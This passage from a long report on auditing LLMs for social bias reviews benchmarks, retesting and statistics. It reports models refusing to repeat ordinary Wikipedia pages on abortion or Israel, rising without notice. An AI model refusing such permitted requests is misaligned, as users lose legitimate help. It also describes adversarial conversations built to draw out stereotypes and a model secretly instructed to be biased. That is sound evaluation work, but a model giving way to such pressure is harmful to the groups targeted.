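GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest scores overall. Their scores on sex differed by 0.09 points, about the size of the sampling error, so CAB doesn't establish which is less biased.

To check the judge, the researchers recruited 75 people online to rate a sample of the answers. Each survey included two identical summaries, and 26 people failed to rate them as the same. The researchers excluded those 26 and two others who gave nearly constant ratings, leaving 47. Two people rating the same question differed about as much as a person and the judge did.

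However, the raters read short summaries of the answers, because the originals often ran to a page. GPT-5.2 wrote the summaries under instructions to look for differences between the groups. The summaries may have left out biased phrasing and made factual differences easier to spot. The check supports using the judge as a rough guide, but it doesn't show that people reading the full answers would find the same bias.

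CAB covers only sex, race and religion, in American English. For each characteristic, building it cost about $150 and testing a new model costs at most about $8, so a caste version would be affordable. It would still need suitable group labels, seed questions and a judge that can detect caste insults.

### Finding biases that nobody listed

CAB's search finds new questions about groups that the researchers chose. *Biases in the Blind Spot* also automates the choice of what to compare. It examines yes-or-no decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions. Without seeing the tested model's answers, a language model reads 30 applications and suggests features that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's religion or how formal the writing is. It also writes instructions for adding and removing each feature, which the program uses to make two versions of many other applications.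 A judge model then discarded 42 percent of the features because their two versions also differed in other ways.

The statistical test uses only the applications for which the decision changed. If the model approves b of them only with the feature and c only without it, McNemar's test calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c).

With b = 60 and c = 30, the result is 900 / 90 = 10, and the p-value is about 0.0016. That would be good evidence of an effect if this were the only feature tested. But if the language model had suggested 100 features, the Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.0005, and the result would not be significant.

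Across seven models, the method found familiar biases and some that testers working from a list of social groups would probably have missed. QwQ-32B was 4.0 points more likely to select candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.8 points more often when the application indicated good English, and 4.4 points more often when the tone was formal. Whether these preferences are unfair depends on the decision. A lender that favours fluent English may disadvantage immigrants, even if nobody mentions where the applicant was born.

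The results were fairly repeatable. In five runs of the loan test on Gemma 3 12B, the method found a gender bias every time and a preference for good English four times. The researchers also gave a model secret instructions to be biased, and the method detected 34 of 40 such biases.

The method deliberately leaves out biases that the tested model mentions in its written reasoning, because the study is about unmentioned influences. It discards a feature if the reasoning cites it in more than 30 percent of the changed decisions. In the admissions test, Grok 4.1 Fast discussed most demographic factors openly and the method reported no biases for it, though the researchers say the biases were still there. An audit for unfairness should keep the discarded features. The method also can't find a bias that the language model never suggests. For example, a model that has little information about caste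 might not suggest varying surnames that indicate it.

Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, looked for unlisted associations in free text. They had three small models write short stories about characters of a given gender, race or religion in 87 locations, such as a school. A larger model listed each character's traits, and a program merged traits with similar meanings. The researchers then calculated how distinctive each trait was for a group:

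S = (n_A − n_min) / N_A

Here n_A is the number of descriptions of group A that include the trait, N_A is the total number of descriptions of group A, and n_min is the count for the other group with the trait least often. They kept a trait if S was above zero and a chi-squared test gave p < 0.05, then removed traits that are true by definition, such as "female" for women.

This produced hundreds of associations per group, including "struggles to communicate" for Asian characters. Two-character stories by Llama 3.2 3B produced 277 for women and 167 for men. These counts are hard to interpret because the formula compares each group only with the one that has the trait least often. Suppose "nervous" appears in 30 of 100 descriptions for each of the Asian, Black and Middle Eastern groups, and in 5 of 100 for White characters. S is 0.25 for each of the first three groups, so the method could record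 three separate associations for a trait that those groups share. Similarly, the published results link "anxious" to both White and Asian characters in stories about law and policy.

Many of the associations are also harmless, such as "determined" for women. The method is useful for getting ideas about what to test, but people still have to decide which associations could hurt someone.

### Conversations with a fixed script

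A single question can't show how a model behaves when the user replies. *FairMT-Bench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,195 scripted conversations with five user messages each. The model's earlier replies stay in the conversation, but they don't change the user's next message. In one kind of script, the user has the model rephrase biased claims and then asks a biased question. In another, the user keeps insisting that a biased request contains no bias. The main score is the share of final replies that GPT-4 labels as biased.

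Bias increased over the five turns in all six models. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, also found more bias in later turns using these scripts. But many of the scripts become more provocative as they go on, so the last message might produce more bias even without the earlier ones. Fan and colleagues checked this by sending the last message on its own. For most models, the full conversation raised the share of biased replies by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points, so the earlier turns had an effect. Gemma 7B was the exception and gave fewer biased replies with the full conversation.

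Fixed scripts can also stop making sense. If the user's third message complains about a refusal but the model hasn't refused anything, the rest of the conversation is unlike anything a real user would write.

### Conversations that respond to the model

*DyMT-ESB* uses a simulated user instead of a script. It takes 240 stereotypes from FairMT-Bench, 40 each about age, appearance, disability, gender, race and religion. GPT-4o-mini is given one stereotype, such as "women are emotional", and starts a conversation about it with the model being tested, without stating the stereotype. After each reply, GPT-4o-mini writes the next message based on the conversation. It also judges each reply, labeling it biased if it endorses the stereotype or treats it as normal.

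The table shows three of the six models. For conversations, it gives the share with at least one biased reply in the first five turns.

| Model | One direct question | Scripted conversation | Responsive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.3% | 40.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.9% | 45.5% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.2% | 48.9% | 18.8% |

The responsive conversations were more coherent, averaging 4.6 to 5.0 out of 5, against 3.0 to 3.5 for the scripts. The researchers also ran a safety filter over the finished conversations. It would have stopped many of the scripted ones by the fifth turn, but fewer of the responsive ones. In a product with such a filter, users might never see much of the bias that the scripts elicit. The researchers caution that the two tests differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of responding to the model.

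The measured rate depends heavily on the simulated user's instructions. The last column averages two versions of them. In one, the user asks neutral follow-up questions, and in the other it tries to draw out bias indirectly. Llama's rate was 11.7 percent with the first version and 25.8 percent with the second, a much larger difference than any between the three models.

### Why longer conversations contain more bias

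When the researchers extended the conversations to ten turns, the first biased reply came after turn five in 8 to 11 percent of them, depending on the model. The average across models was highest for religion (13 percent) and lowest for age (5 percent). The researchers call this "late-emerging bias" and recommend longer tests.

However, the share of conversations with at least one biased reply can never fall as the conversation goes on. If every reply has the same independent chance p of being biased, the share after T replies is

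1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

If each reply has an independent 3 percent chance of being biased, the chance of at least one biased reply is 14 percent after five replies and 26 percent after ten. In 12 percent of conversations, the first biased reply would therefore come after the fifth. These conversations would seem to show late-emerging bias, even though the model was no more biased at the end than at the start. The study's figures for each turn rise and fall without a consistent trend.

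The same calculation accounts for much of the gap between single questions and conversations, because a five-turn conversation gives a model five chances to produce a biased reply. At Gemma's rate of 3.3 percent, five independent direct questions would produce at least one biased reply 16 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in conversations. The corresponding figures are 19 and 18.8 percent for Llama, and 50 and 18.3 percent for Qwen. The researchers suggest that single questions can underestimate bias. People who chat for longer will see more biased replies, but these results don't show that conversation makes each reply more likely to be biased.

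Replies in the same conversation probably aren't independent either. If every reply had the same independent chance of bias, the cumulative figures for the three models in the table would have risen about 15 points between turns five and ten, but they rose only 8 to 11. Bias also returned after an unbiased reply in 8 to 10 percent of their conversations, compared with at most 5 percent if replies were independent and each had about a 4 percent chance of bias. Both results would make sense if some stereotypes elicit bias repeatedly and others rarely do. The comparison is rough, because the published figures may combine the two versions of the simulated user differently, and the researchers didn't rerun the whole test. Testers should report the cumulative figure, the rate per reply, and how often biased replies occur in the same conversation.

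Conversation can also hide a bias. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question 30 times, either in separate chats or in one long chat. When a question called for a random choice, GPT-4o gave its favourite answer 77 percent of the time in separate chats but 29 percent in the long one, because it could see its earlier answers and vary them. When the question asked for a preference, the share fell only from 89 to 68 percent. Most people ask a question once, so a test that repeats it within one chat could make the model look more balanced than it is for them.

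### Comparing models that took different tests

A test that adapts to a model's answers gives each model different messages. A model that answers briefly may get different follow-up questions from one that answers at length, and the difference in their scores could come from the questions. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the simulated user adapts to each reply but has to pursue the same planned objectives with every model. A tester could also send one model the user messages written for another, to see how much of the difference in scores comes from the messages.

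*DyMT-ESB* also doesn't compare groups. Its conversation about women being emotional has no counterpart about men, so it measures how often a model goes along with a stereotype, not whether the model treats women and men differently. Adding a counterpart would be difficult because, as in OpenAI's study of real chats, the two conversations would diverge after the first reply.

Simulated users differ from real ones in other ways. In *DyMT-ESB*, the simulated user's instructions give it a stereotype to pursue and define each type of bias, but few real users would return to one stereotype for ten turns. For ImpactBench, five experts rated the realism of the simulated users from 1 to 10. Such ratings help in choosing a simulator, but they don't show that its conversations contain bias as often as real ones.

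Questions selected for one model can also be unfair to it in a comparison. Fan and colleagues made a harder version of their benchmark from the conversations where their six models did worst. Those six models gave biased replies about 17 percent of the time on the full benchmark and 73 percent on the harder version. Nine models that weren't used to select the conversations averaged 50 percent on the harder version. The original six were bound to do badly on a test made from their own failures, though some of the nine are also newer or larger, which may explain part of the difference.

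CAB avoids this by excluding the six models used in the search from the final comparison. Its researchers also checked whether models did worse on questions generated with a model from the same family, and found no significant difference.

### From cases to rates

A search can show that a model sometimes gives biased answers, but not how often users get them. CAB's search saved 3 percent of the questions it tried, but that figure doesn't measure how common bias is, because the search kept returning to topics that had worked. The paper also reports that more than 65 percent of the questions about sex produced a biased answer from at least one of the nine models, but each model's own rate could be much lower. If the models were independent, a rate of only 11 percent for each would produce that result.

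Searches also produce false alarms. The search for racial bias tried 11,521 questions and saved 223. If the judge misclassified random variation as bias 2 percent of the time, the search would save about 230 questions by chance. Taking three answers per group makes such mistakes less likely but can't rule them out.

A tester should therefore rerun the saved questions on the same model and score the new answers. A placebo test would also help. In this test, the model answers the same version of a question six times, and the tester labels three answers "male" and three "female". Any bias the judge reports between the two groups is a false alarm.

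To estimate how often users encounter bias, a tester needs a random sample of real requests. The overall rate is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,

where each w is the share of requests on one topic and each r is the share of those requests that get a biased answer. Suppose the search finds bias in advice about negotiating pay, and a random sample of requests on that topic gets biased answers 10 percent of the time. If 0.5 percent of all requests are about negotiating pay, the topic adds 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. That is small enough to fit with OpenAI's finding of less than 0.1 percent for gender stereotypes, but one in ten people asking for help with their pay would still get a biased answer.

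Testers can make this estimate with fewer samples if they use a search to find which topics to sample most heavily, then weight each topic by how common it is. Developers can get those weights from their own records, but outside researchers usually can't. This makes it much easier for outside researchers to find biased answers than to estimate how many people receive them.

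## Repeating the test as models change

A bias test describes a model as it was on the day of the test. Most companies use a model over the internet by sending requests to a name such as "gpt-4.1", and the provider decides which model handles them. The provider can change how the same model runs, for example by adding a safety filter or changing a default setting. It can also switch to a different model under the same name, or withdraw the model. After any of these changes, an old result may no longer describe what users get.

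### The same audit three times in 13 months

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how long an audit result lasts. Models acting as venture-capital investors read a startup's pitch and a short founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. For a given pitch, only the founder's name and university varied. The name suggested a gender and one of six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma). Three universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua), and three were less prestigious but in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology).

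Facchini combined 36 names with six universities to make 216 profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model for each pitch. In September 2025, Facchini tested four models on one pitch. A year later, six models judged the same pitch, and in October 2026 six models judged that pitch and five new ones. The three rounds took 248,400 calls in total.

The main measure was

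d = (average amount for elite founders − average amount for the others) / standard deviation of the amounts.

The elite advantage remained positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across five providers. In October 2026 it was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini doesn't call the advantage unfair, since an elite degree isn't a protected characteristic and investors may have reasons to value it. It served as a test case because it is large and common to all the models, which makes changes in it easier to detect.

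GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four original models still available under its old name in September 2026. Its elite advantage had fallen from d = 0.47 to 0.37, or from roughly €17,000 to €13,000. Its advantage for French names over White American ones had fallen from 0.30 to 0. The prompts were identical, character for character, so they can't explain these changes. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite advantage was 0.38.

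The evidence that the elite advantage itself shrank is weak. The fall is significant if every answer is treated as independent (p = 0.029), but the answers concern only 36 names. Accounting for this raises the p-value to 0.084, and also correcting for testing nine effects raises it to 0.585. A joint test of all nine effects gives stronger evidence that something changed (p = 0.005). But the 2025 data don't include which model answered, and Facchini formed the hypotheses about change after collecting the first two rounds.

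Claude Fable 5.1's result rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, although the model's name stayed the same. This was a larger change than GPT-4.1 showed in a year. The pace of Claude's October run was oddly uneven, with the first five repetitions taking 48 minutes and the other twenty only 18. Facchini repeated the test just once on each model, so we can't tell whether the rise was a lasting change or the usual variation between runs.

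### When a new model hides an old bias

The replacement models also favoured elite founders, but not always in the same way. In 2025, DeepSeek's model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But the gap in the amounts given to funded founders fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so a tester who looked only at those amounts would have reported a large improvement.

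Mistral's results could mislead a tester in the opposite direction. Between its old and new models, the gap fell from about €24,000 to about €20,000, but d rose from 0.23 to 0.51. This happened because d is the gap divided by the standard deviation, which fell from €106,000 to €39,000. A tester who repeats an audit should therefore also report the gap in its original units.

### How much notice providers gave

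Facchini also read the documentation and contracts of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's model. The table shows what happened to the four original models.

| Original model | What happened | Notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | None | 3.5 months |
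| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Together AI withdrew it from the service Facchini had used on 14 May 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is documented |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice. The companies can edit the documentation that contains these promises, and none of the standard contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same.

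Those notice periods are for retirements. OpenAI's documentation also says that its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can alter the output of an unchanged model, but it gives no dates. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a list of changes on its website, but a customer who looked only at the model's answers wouldn't have known.

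### Later generations can be more biased

A company might skip the new test if it could assume that each release is less biased than the last. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, found no such steady improvement. They asked 12 models to invent "diverse user profiles", each with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and interest, and collected 10,000 profiles per model. They then measured how strongly the first four characteristics were linked to the last four, using Cramér's V:

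V = √(χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1)))

Here n is the number of profiles, k and r are the numbers of categories in the two variables (for example, gender and occupation), and χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the variables were unrelated. Cao and colleagues rescaled V so that a score above 1 means a very strong link. The table shows the average of their scores for each characteristic in five generations of OpenAI models.

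| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.11 | 1.26 |
| Gender | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Ethnicity | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| All | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The overall score fell for two generations and then rose above its starting point. The gender score, by contrast, was lowest in GPT-4 and ended only slightly higher than it began, so a tester who tracked gender alone would have missed most of the later rise in the overall score.

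The rebound is harder to interpret, however, because V measures the strength of a link but not its direction. GPT-5 gave 22 percent of its lesbian characters jobs in IT, compared with an average of 3.7 percent in OpenAI's earlier models. Few people would call that a stereotype, but V counts any uneven pattern as bias. The table is good evidence that the links grew stronger, but weaker evidence that the profiles became more harmful.

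Open models, which anyone can download, show similarly uneven progress. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five benchmarks, including BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, using 200 questions per benchmark, each in three wordings. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points, up or down, from one generation to the next. The researchers estimate that chance alone would produce a change of about 2.2 points. Of the changes, 47.5 percent were for the worse. Qwen's accuracy on BBQ rose from 41 percent to 65, then fell to 43.

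The chance figure assumes that a model's answers to the three wordings are independent. If the answers were always the same, chance would produce changes of about 4 points. That is still well below 8, but close to the average change of 4.5 points on CrowS-Pairs. The changes on BBQ were much larger, at 14.6 points on average, but the score there was plain accuracy on questions with and without the answer in the text, so a model can improve it just by reading better. The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and some generations were larger than the ones before them.

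### Looking for changes nobody announced

Retesting after each release won't catch a change that the provider doesn't announce. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that sends models the same requests at regular intervals. Every two weeks in the summer of 2025, it prompted GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and later GPT-5 to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, and recorded refusals. Each week it also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate service that flags harmful text. AI Watchman measures refusals by topic rather than differences between groups, but a bias test could run on the same schedule.

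The moderation endpoint stayed constant between public updates, but all the chat models' refusal rates changed. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent in the second half of August, and GPT-5's rate for pages about abortion rose from 0 to 20 percent in early September, both without an announcement from OpenAI.

The rise for GPT-5 came from only two pages, and the system had requested each page once per round. So when abortion refusals by GPT-4.1 rose a few days later, Dai and colleagues repeated some requests 100 times. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular rounds, so one request per round can easily miss such a page. The researchers conclude that refusals probably did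 increase, but they have no 100-request tests from before the rise for comparison.

AI Watchman detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't repeat", and it needed an almost entirely new list of phrases for GPT-5. GPT-5 also tended to offer a summary or leave out a passage instead of refusing outright, and the system doesn't count every such reply as a refusal. GPT-5's refusal rate was 1.2 percent, against 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1, but part of that difference comes from these uncounted replies.

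### Why testing every week produces false alarms

Suppose a tester collects a new set of texts every week and checks for a difference between two groups at the 5 percent level. False alarms build up over repeated tests just as they do over many comparisons. If the model treats the groups equally, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93,

and the average number is 2.6. Adding each week's texts to the earlier ones and testing the whole collection again helps, but not enough. After 50 such tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 32 percent, and it keeps rising.

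The Bonferroni correction described earlier would fix this if the tester knew in advance how many tests there would be. Without a fixed end date, the tester could halve the threshold each week, to 2.5 percent in the first week, 1.25 in the second and so on. By the tenth week it would be about 0.005 percent, and the test could detect only very large differences.

### Betting that the model is unfair

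Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that the tester can check after every observation and stop at any time. The tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on a difference between groups A and B. After each pair of outputs, the wealth becomes

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(Aₜ − Bₜ)).

Aₜ and Bₜ are the scores of the two outputs, each between 0 and 1. The tester must choose the bet λₜ before seeing the pair, making it positive if they expect A to score higher and negative if they expect B to. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

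If the model is fair, A − B averages zero, so no betting strategy makes the tester's wealth grow on average. Suppose 1,000 testers each start with a wealth of 1, audit a fair model, and stop if they reach 20. Their total wealth stays at 1,000 on average, so on average at most 50 of them, or 5 percent, ever reach 20, however long they continue.

Here is a short run with a constant bet of 0.5, where 1 means that the scorer labelled the text as biased:

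| Pair | Text about A | Text about B | Multiply by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.69 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.53 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.80 |

Four more pairs in which only the text about A is biased would bring the wealth to 19.2, just below the alarm threshold. A fifth would bring it to 28.8, and the tester would conclude that the model treats the groups differently.

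Real runs take longer. With true rates of 30 percent for A and 18 percent for B, the best constant bet is about 0.32, and the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 150 pairs on average. A bet of 0.5 is too large for that gap and takes about 240 pairs. Since testers don't know the true rates, Chugg and colleagues use a rule that starts with a bet of zero and adjusts it after each pair, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5. The expected number of pairs grows a little faster than 1/Δ² as the gap Δ shrinks, so halving the gap takes more than four times as many pairs.

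The researchers compared betting with a standard test on credit, census and health-insurance data. Repeating the standard test produced far too many false alarms without a correction, and the corrected version was usually slower than betting. In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and betting still detected the change while keeping false alarms within the limit. The models in these experiments made predictions about people, so the speed won't necessarily be the same for generated text.

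### Adapting the betting test to language models

A language model will rarely have a gap of exactly zero, so the basic test would eventually sound an alarm for almost any model. Chugg and colleagues also give a version that tolerates gaps up to a chosen size ε. The tester keeps two wealths, one for each direction, and multiplies the first by 1 + λ(A − B − ε) and the second by 1 + λ(B − A − ε). The test sounds an alarm when either wealth reaches 2/α, which is 40 when α = 0.05.

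A company could base ε on the gap that its last full audit found acceptable. The upper end of the audit's confidence interval is a safer choice than the measured gap, which is an estimate. If the audit measured 5 points and the true gap was 6, an alarm set at 5 would eventually sound although nothing had changed.

If the tester resets the wealth to 1 after each release, every restart adds its own 5 percent risk of a false alarm. With six independent restarts a year, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 26 percent. To keep the yearly risk within 5 percent, the tester can divide that 5 percent among the planned restarts.

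The guarantee also applies only to the scores and prompts the tester uses. If the scorer gives different scores because of a group's name, the wealth will grow even when the model is fair. And if the tester reuses the same ten prompts every week, an alarm may reflect a difference on those prompts that doesn't extend to others, just as Facchini's thousands of answers concerned only 36 names.

### Irrelevant details as a baseline

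A model's answers may shift slightly in response to any detail, even one unrelated to bias. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) studied whether later training made models more likely to doubt a social-media post when the person who wrote it had a lower-status job, such as line cook instead of accountant. To measure the ordinary shifts, they also included a favourite colour, star sign, season and pet in the writers' profiles.

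They calculated how much the effect of the author's job changed between two versions of a model. They then made the same calculation for 12 meaningless comparisons, such as two star signs against two others, and estimated the drift as

σ² = max(0, average squared change − average squared standard error).

Subtracting the squared standard error removes the part that comes from sampling. A change in the effect of the job, Δ, counts only if

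Δ − 1.96 × √(SE² + σ²) > 0,

where SE is the standard error of Δ.

Suppose the gap between two groups grows by 3 points from January to February, with a standard error of 1. The usual interval runs from about 1 to 5, so the change looks real. But if the meaningless comparisons give σ² = 4, adding that variance widens the interval to run from −1.4 to 7.4, and the change could be ordinary drift.

In an earlier stage of the project, training changed a model's reaction to a favourite-colour emoji by as much as 0.029 on the researchers' scale, about the size of the job effect. After adjusting for drift, the researchers still found that doubt about people in lower-status jobs increased in two models, OLMo-2 32B and Tülu-3 70B, by under one percentage point.

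AlDahoul and Zaki compared stages of training rather than dates, but the formula also works for monthly tests. It requires irrelevant details in the prompts from the first round, because a tester can't add them to old outputs later. Some details may be more relevant than they look. A hobby can suggest a person's class or gender, so a star sign is probably a better choice.

### What the law requires

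New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use AI tools in hiring to have an independent auditor test those tools for bias. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), by the city's Public Advocate, describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. Facchini notes that an audit can serve as evidence for up to a year. By that standard, a September 2025 audit of a tool built on Gemini 2.0 Flash could have remained current for three months after Google shut the model down.

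The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The law firm WilmerHale tells clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, though that warning is about the department's work in general.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires a company that offers a high-risk AI system to monitor it for as long as it is in use. Hiring systems count as high-risk, but venture-capital screening does not. A company that builds its hiring tool on another firm's model therefore has to watch for changes to a model it doesn't control. It may not be told about those changes, since Facchini finds nothing in the Act that sets a notice period for them.

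Under the Act's original timetable, the duties for hiring systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, so employers need to check which date applies.

### Retesting by the calendar or after a change

Yearly audits are easy to plan and enforce, but too infrequent for models that providers replace within months. Three of Facchini's four original models were gone within nine months of the first round of testing. Fan, Li and colleagues recommend retesting after every substantially new release, and their data don't support any fixed interval in months.

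Retesting only after an announced change has the opposite weakness. It would have caught the retirements and Google's redirect, if somebody had been reading the announcements, but not the rise in GPT-4.1's refusals or the shift in its investment decisions.

Frequent testing can be expensive. One AI Watchman round cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Weekly rounds on all three models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and repeating every request 100 times would raise that above $1 million. Smaller tests are much cheaper. The CAB benchmark reportedly costs at most $8 per model and characteristic, so testing one model for one characteristic every week would cost at most about $400 a year.

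Checking the scorer against people costs more than that. At the £165 per group estimated earlier, a check for two groups would cost £330. Weekly checks would come to about £17,000 a year, while checks after each of four releases would come to only £1,320. Checking after releases makes sense because a new model may write differently enough to cause scoring errors, as GPT-5 did with AI Watchman's list of phrases.

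It is sensible to run a small weekly test, using the betting method and a few irrelevant details, and a full audit whenever the provider announces a change or the weekly test raises an alarm. The full audit should include new prompts and a human check of the scorer. A yearly audit is still worth requiring as a minimum, because the weekly test may not cover every bias.

Companies can also make changes easier to trace. Facchini advises them to request a fixed version of a model where the provider offers one, record which version answered each request, and save the exact prompts. They should also save the outputs so that they can rescore them if the scorer or the definition of bias changes. A company that runs an open model on its own computers avoids most of this problem because it decides when the model changes. For other companies, a version record helps but isn't enough. Facchini recorded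 the same version in both rounds with Claude Fable 5.1.

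## Learning from people who disagree about what is biased

Checking a scorer against people's judgments works only if people agree about which texts are biased, and often they don't. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a collection of social-media comments in which two people rating the same comment disagreed about whether it was toxic 35.9 percent of the time. Researchers usually settle such disagreements by majority vote. This amounts to choosing whose opinion counts, and it can hide a bias that the people it targets would recognise at once.

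### What a majority vote leaves out

Research teams typically hire raters online, give them written instructions and have several people label each text. Five raters labeled each comment in the data that Gordon and colleagues used, and three labeled each of the 20,148 posts in HateXplain. The teams then treat the majority label as the correct answer when they train classifiers and check scorers.

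Suppose 100 people, 10 of them Dalits, read a sentence that a chatbot wrote about Dalits. Nine of the 10 Dalits object to it, as do 10 of the other 90 readers. Because only 19 of the 100 object, the majority label is "not biased", even though 90 percent of the Dalits object, compared with 11 percent of everyone else. With only 10 Dalit readers, the 90 percent is imprecise (the 95 percent interval runs from about 60 to 98), but even the lower end of the interval is a majority.

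Most datasets have far fewer than 100 raters per text. If a researcher picks five of these 100 at random, there is a 58 percent chance that none of the five is Dalit, and only a 5 percent chance that most of the five object to the sentence. A judge model that flagged the sentence would usually appear to be wrong. If the chatbot wrote many such sentences, a test based on majority labels would underestimate its bias against Dalits.

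Training a classifier on every rater's label, instead of on the majority vote, doesn't solve this. Gordon and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives one answer per text makes the fewest errors by predicting the opinion of the largest group. They cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier scored 0.95 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1, but only 0.73 once researchers took the minority's labels into account.

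*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) cites a 2023 study that fits the invented example. In that study, Eve Fleisig and co-authors argue that the majority can be systematically wrong when few raters belong to the group a statement targets. They recovered some of the lost information by modelling that group's ratings.

### Why raters disagree

If nine out of 10 raters object to a text, their objections are unlikely to be accidents, but a single objection might be. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources of disagreement: raters misunderstanding the task or making mistakes, ambiguous instructions, and differences in values. The first calls for better training and quality control, the second for clearer instructions, and the third for a decision about how to accommodate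 different views.

They found examples in DICES, a 2023 dataset that was an early attempt to record disagreement about chatbots in detail. In the part they used, 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations, which gives 43,050 ratings, and the dataset includes the raters' gender, age, education and ethnicity. Raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the reply was harmless. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts who supplied the reference labels considered such replies safe, but the instructions weren't clear on this point.

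Muhumuza and colleagues looked for signs of carelessness in HateXplain, whose raters labelled each post "hateful", "offensive" or "normal" and highlighted the words that justified their choice. In 42.6 percent of the disputed posts in the test set, all the raters agreed that the post was at least offensive and disagreed only about whether it was hateful. Among pairs of raters who chose different labels for those posts, 58 percent had at least half of their highlighted words in common, and some had highlighted exactly the same words.

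This is good evidence that the raters had read the posts. It doesn't show that they held different values, because raters who were unsure how "hateful" differs from "offensive" would also highlight the same slur and choose different labels. The remaining 57 percent of disputed posts matter more for measuring bias, because at least one rater labeled each of them normal.

Raters also know different things. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, describe two raters who disagreed about a tweet that mentioned a "lemonade moment". One took it as a reference to Beyoncé, who has an album called *Lemonade*, and the other thought it was nonsense. A rater who doesn't know that upper castes have kept Dalits out of temples may see nothing wrong with a sentence that alludes to it. Explaining the history might change that rater's mind, but probably not the mind of someone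 who already knows it and still considers the sentence acceptable.

A tester can partly separate these causes by asking raters again. Showing a rater the same text twice reveals how often they contradict themselves. If a clearer definition removes the disagreement, the instructions were unclear, and if background information removes it, the raters knew different things. Disagreement that remains after these checks is more likely to be about values.

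### Predicting the spread of answers

One way to preserve disagreement among raters is to train a classifier to predict how their answers divide. If two raters call a post hateful and one calls it offensive, the training target is 67 percent hateful and 33 percent offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues compared this method with training on majority labels and with a model that averaged separate outputs for each of 106 raters. The last column gives the models' average confidence in their wrong answers on posts where raters disagreed only over whether the post was "hateful" or "offensive".

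| Training | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
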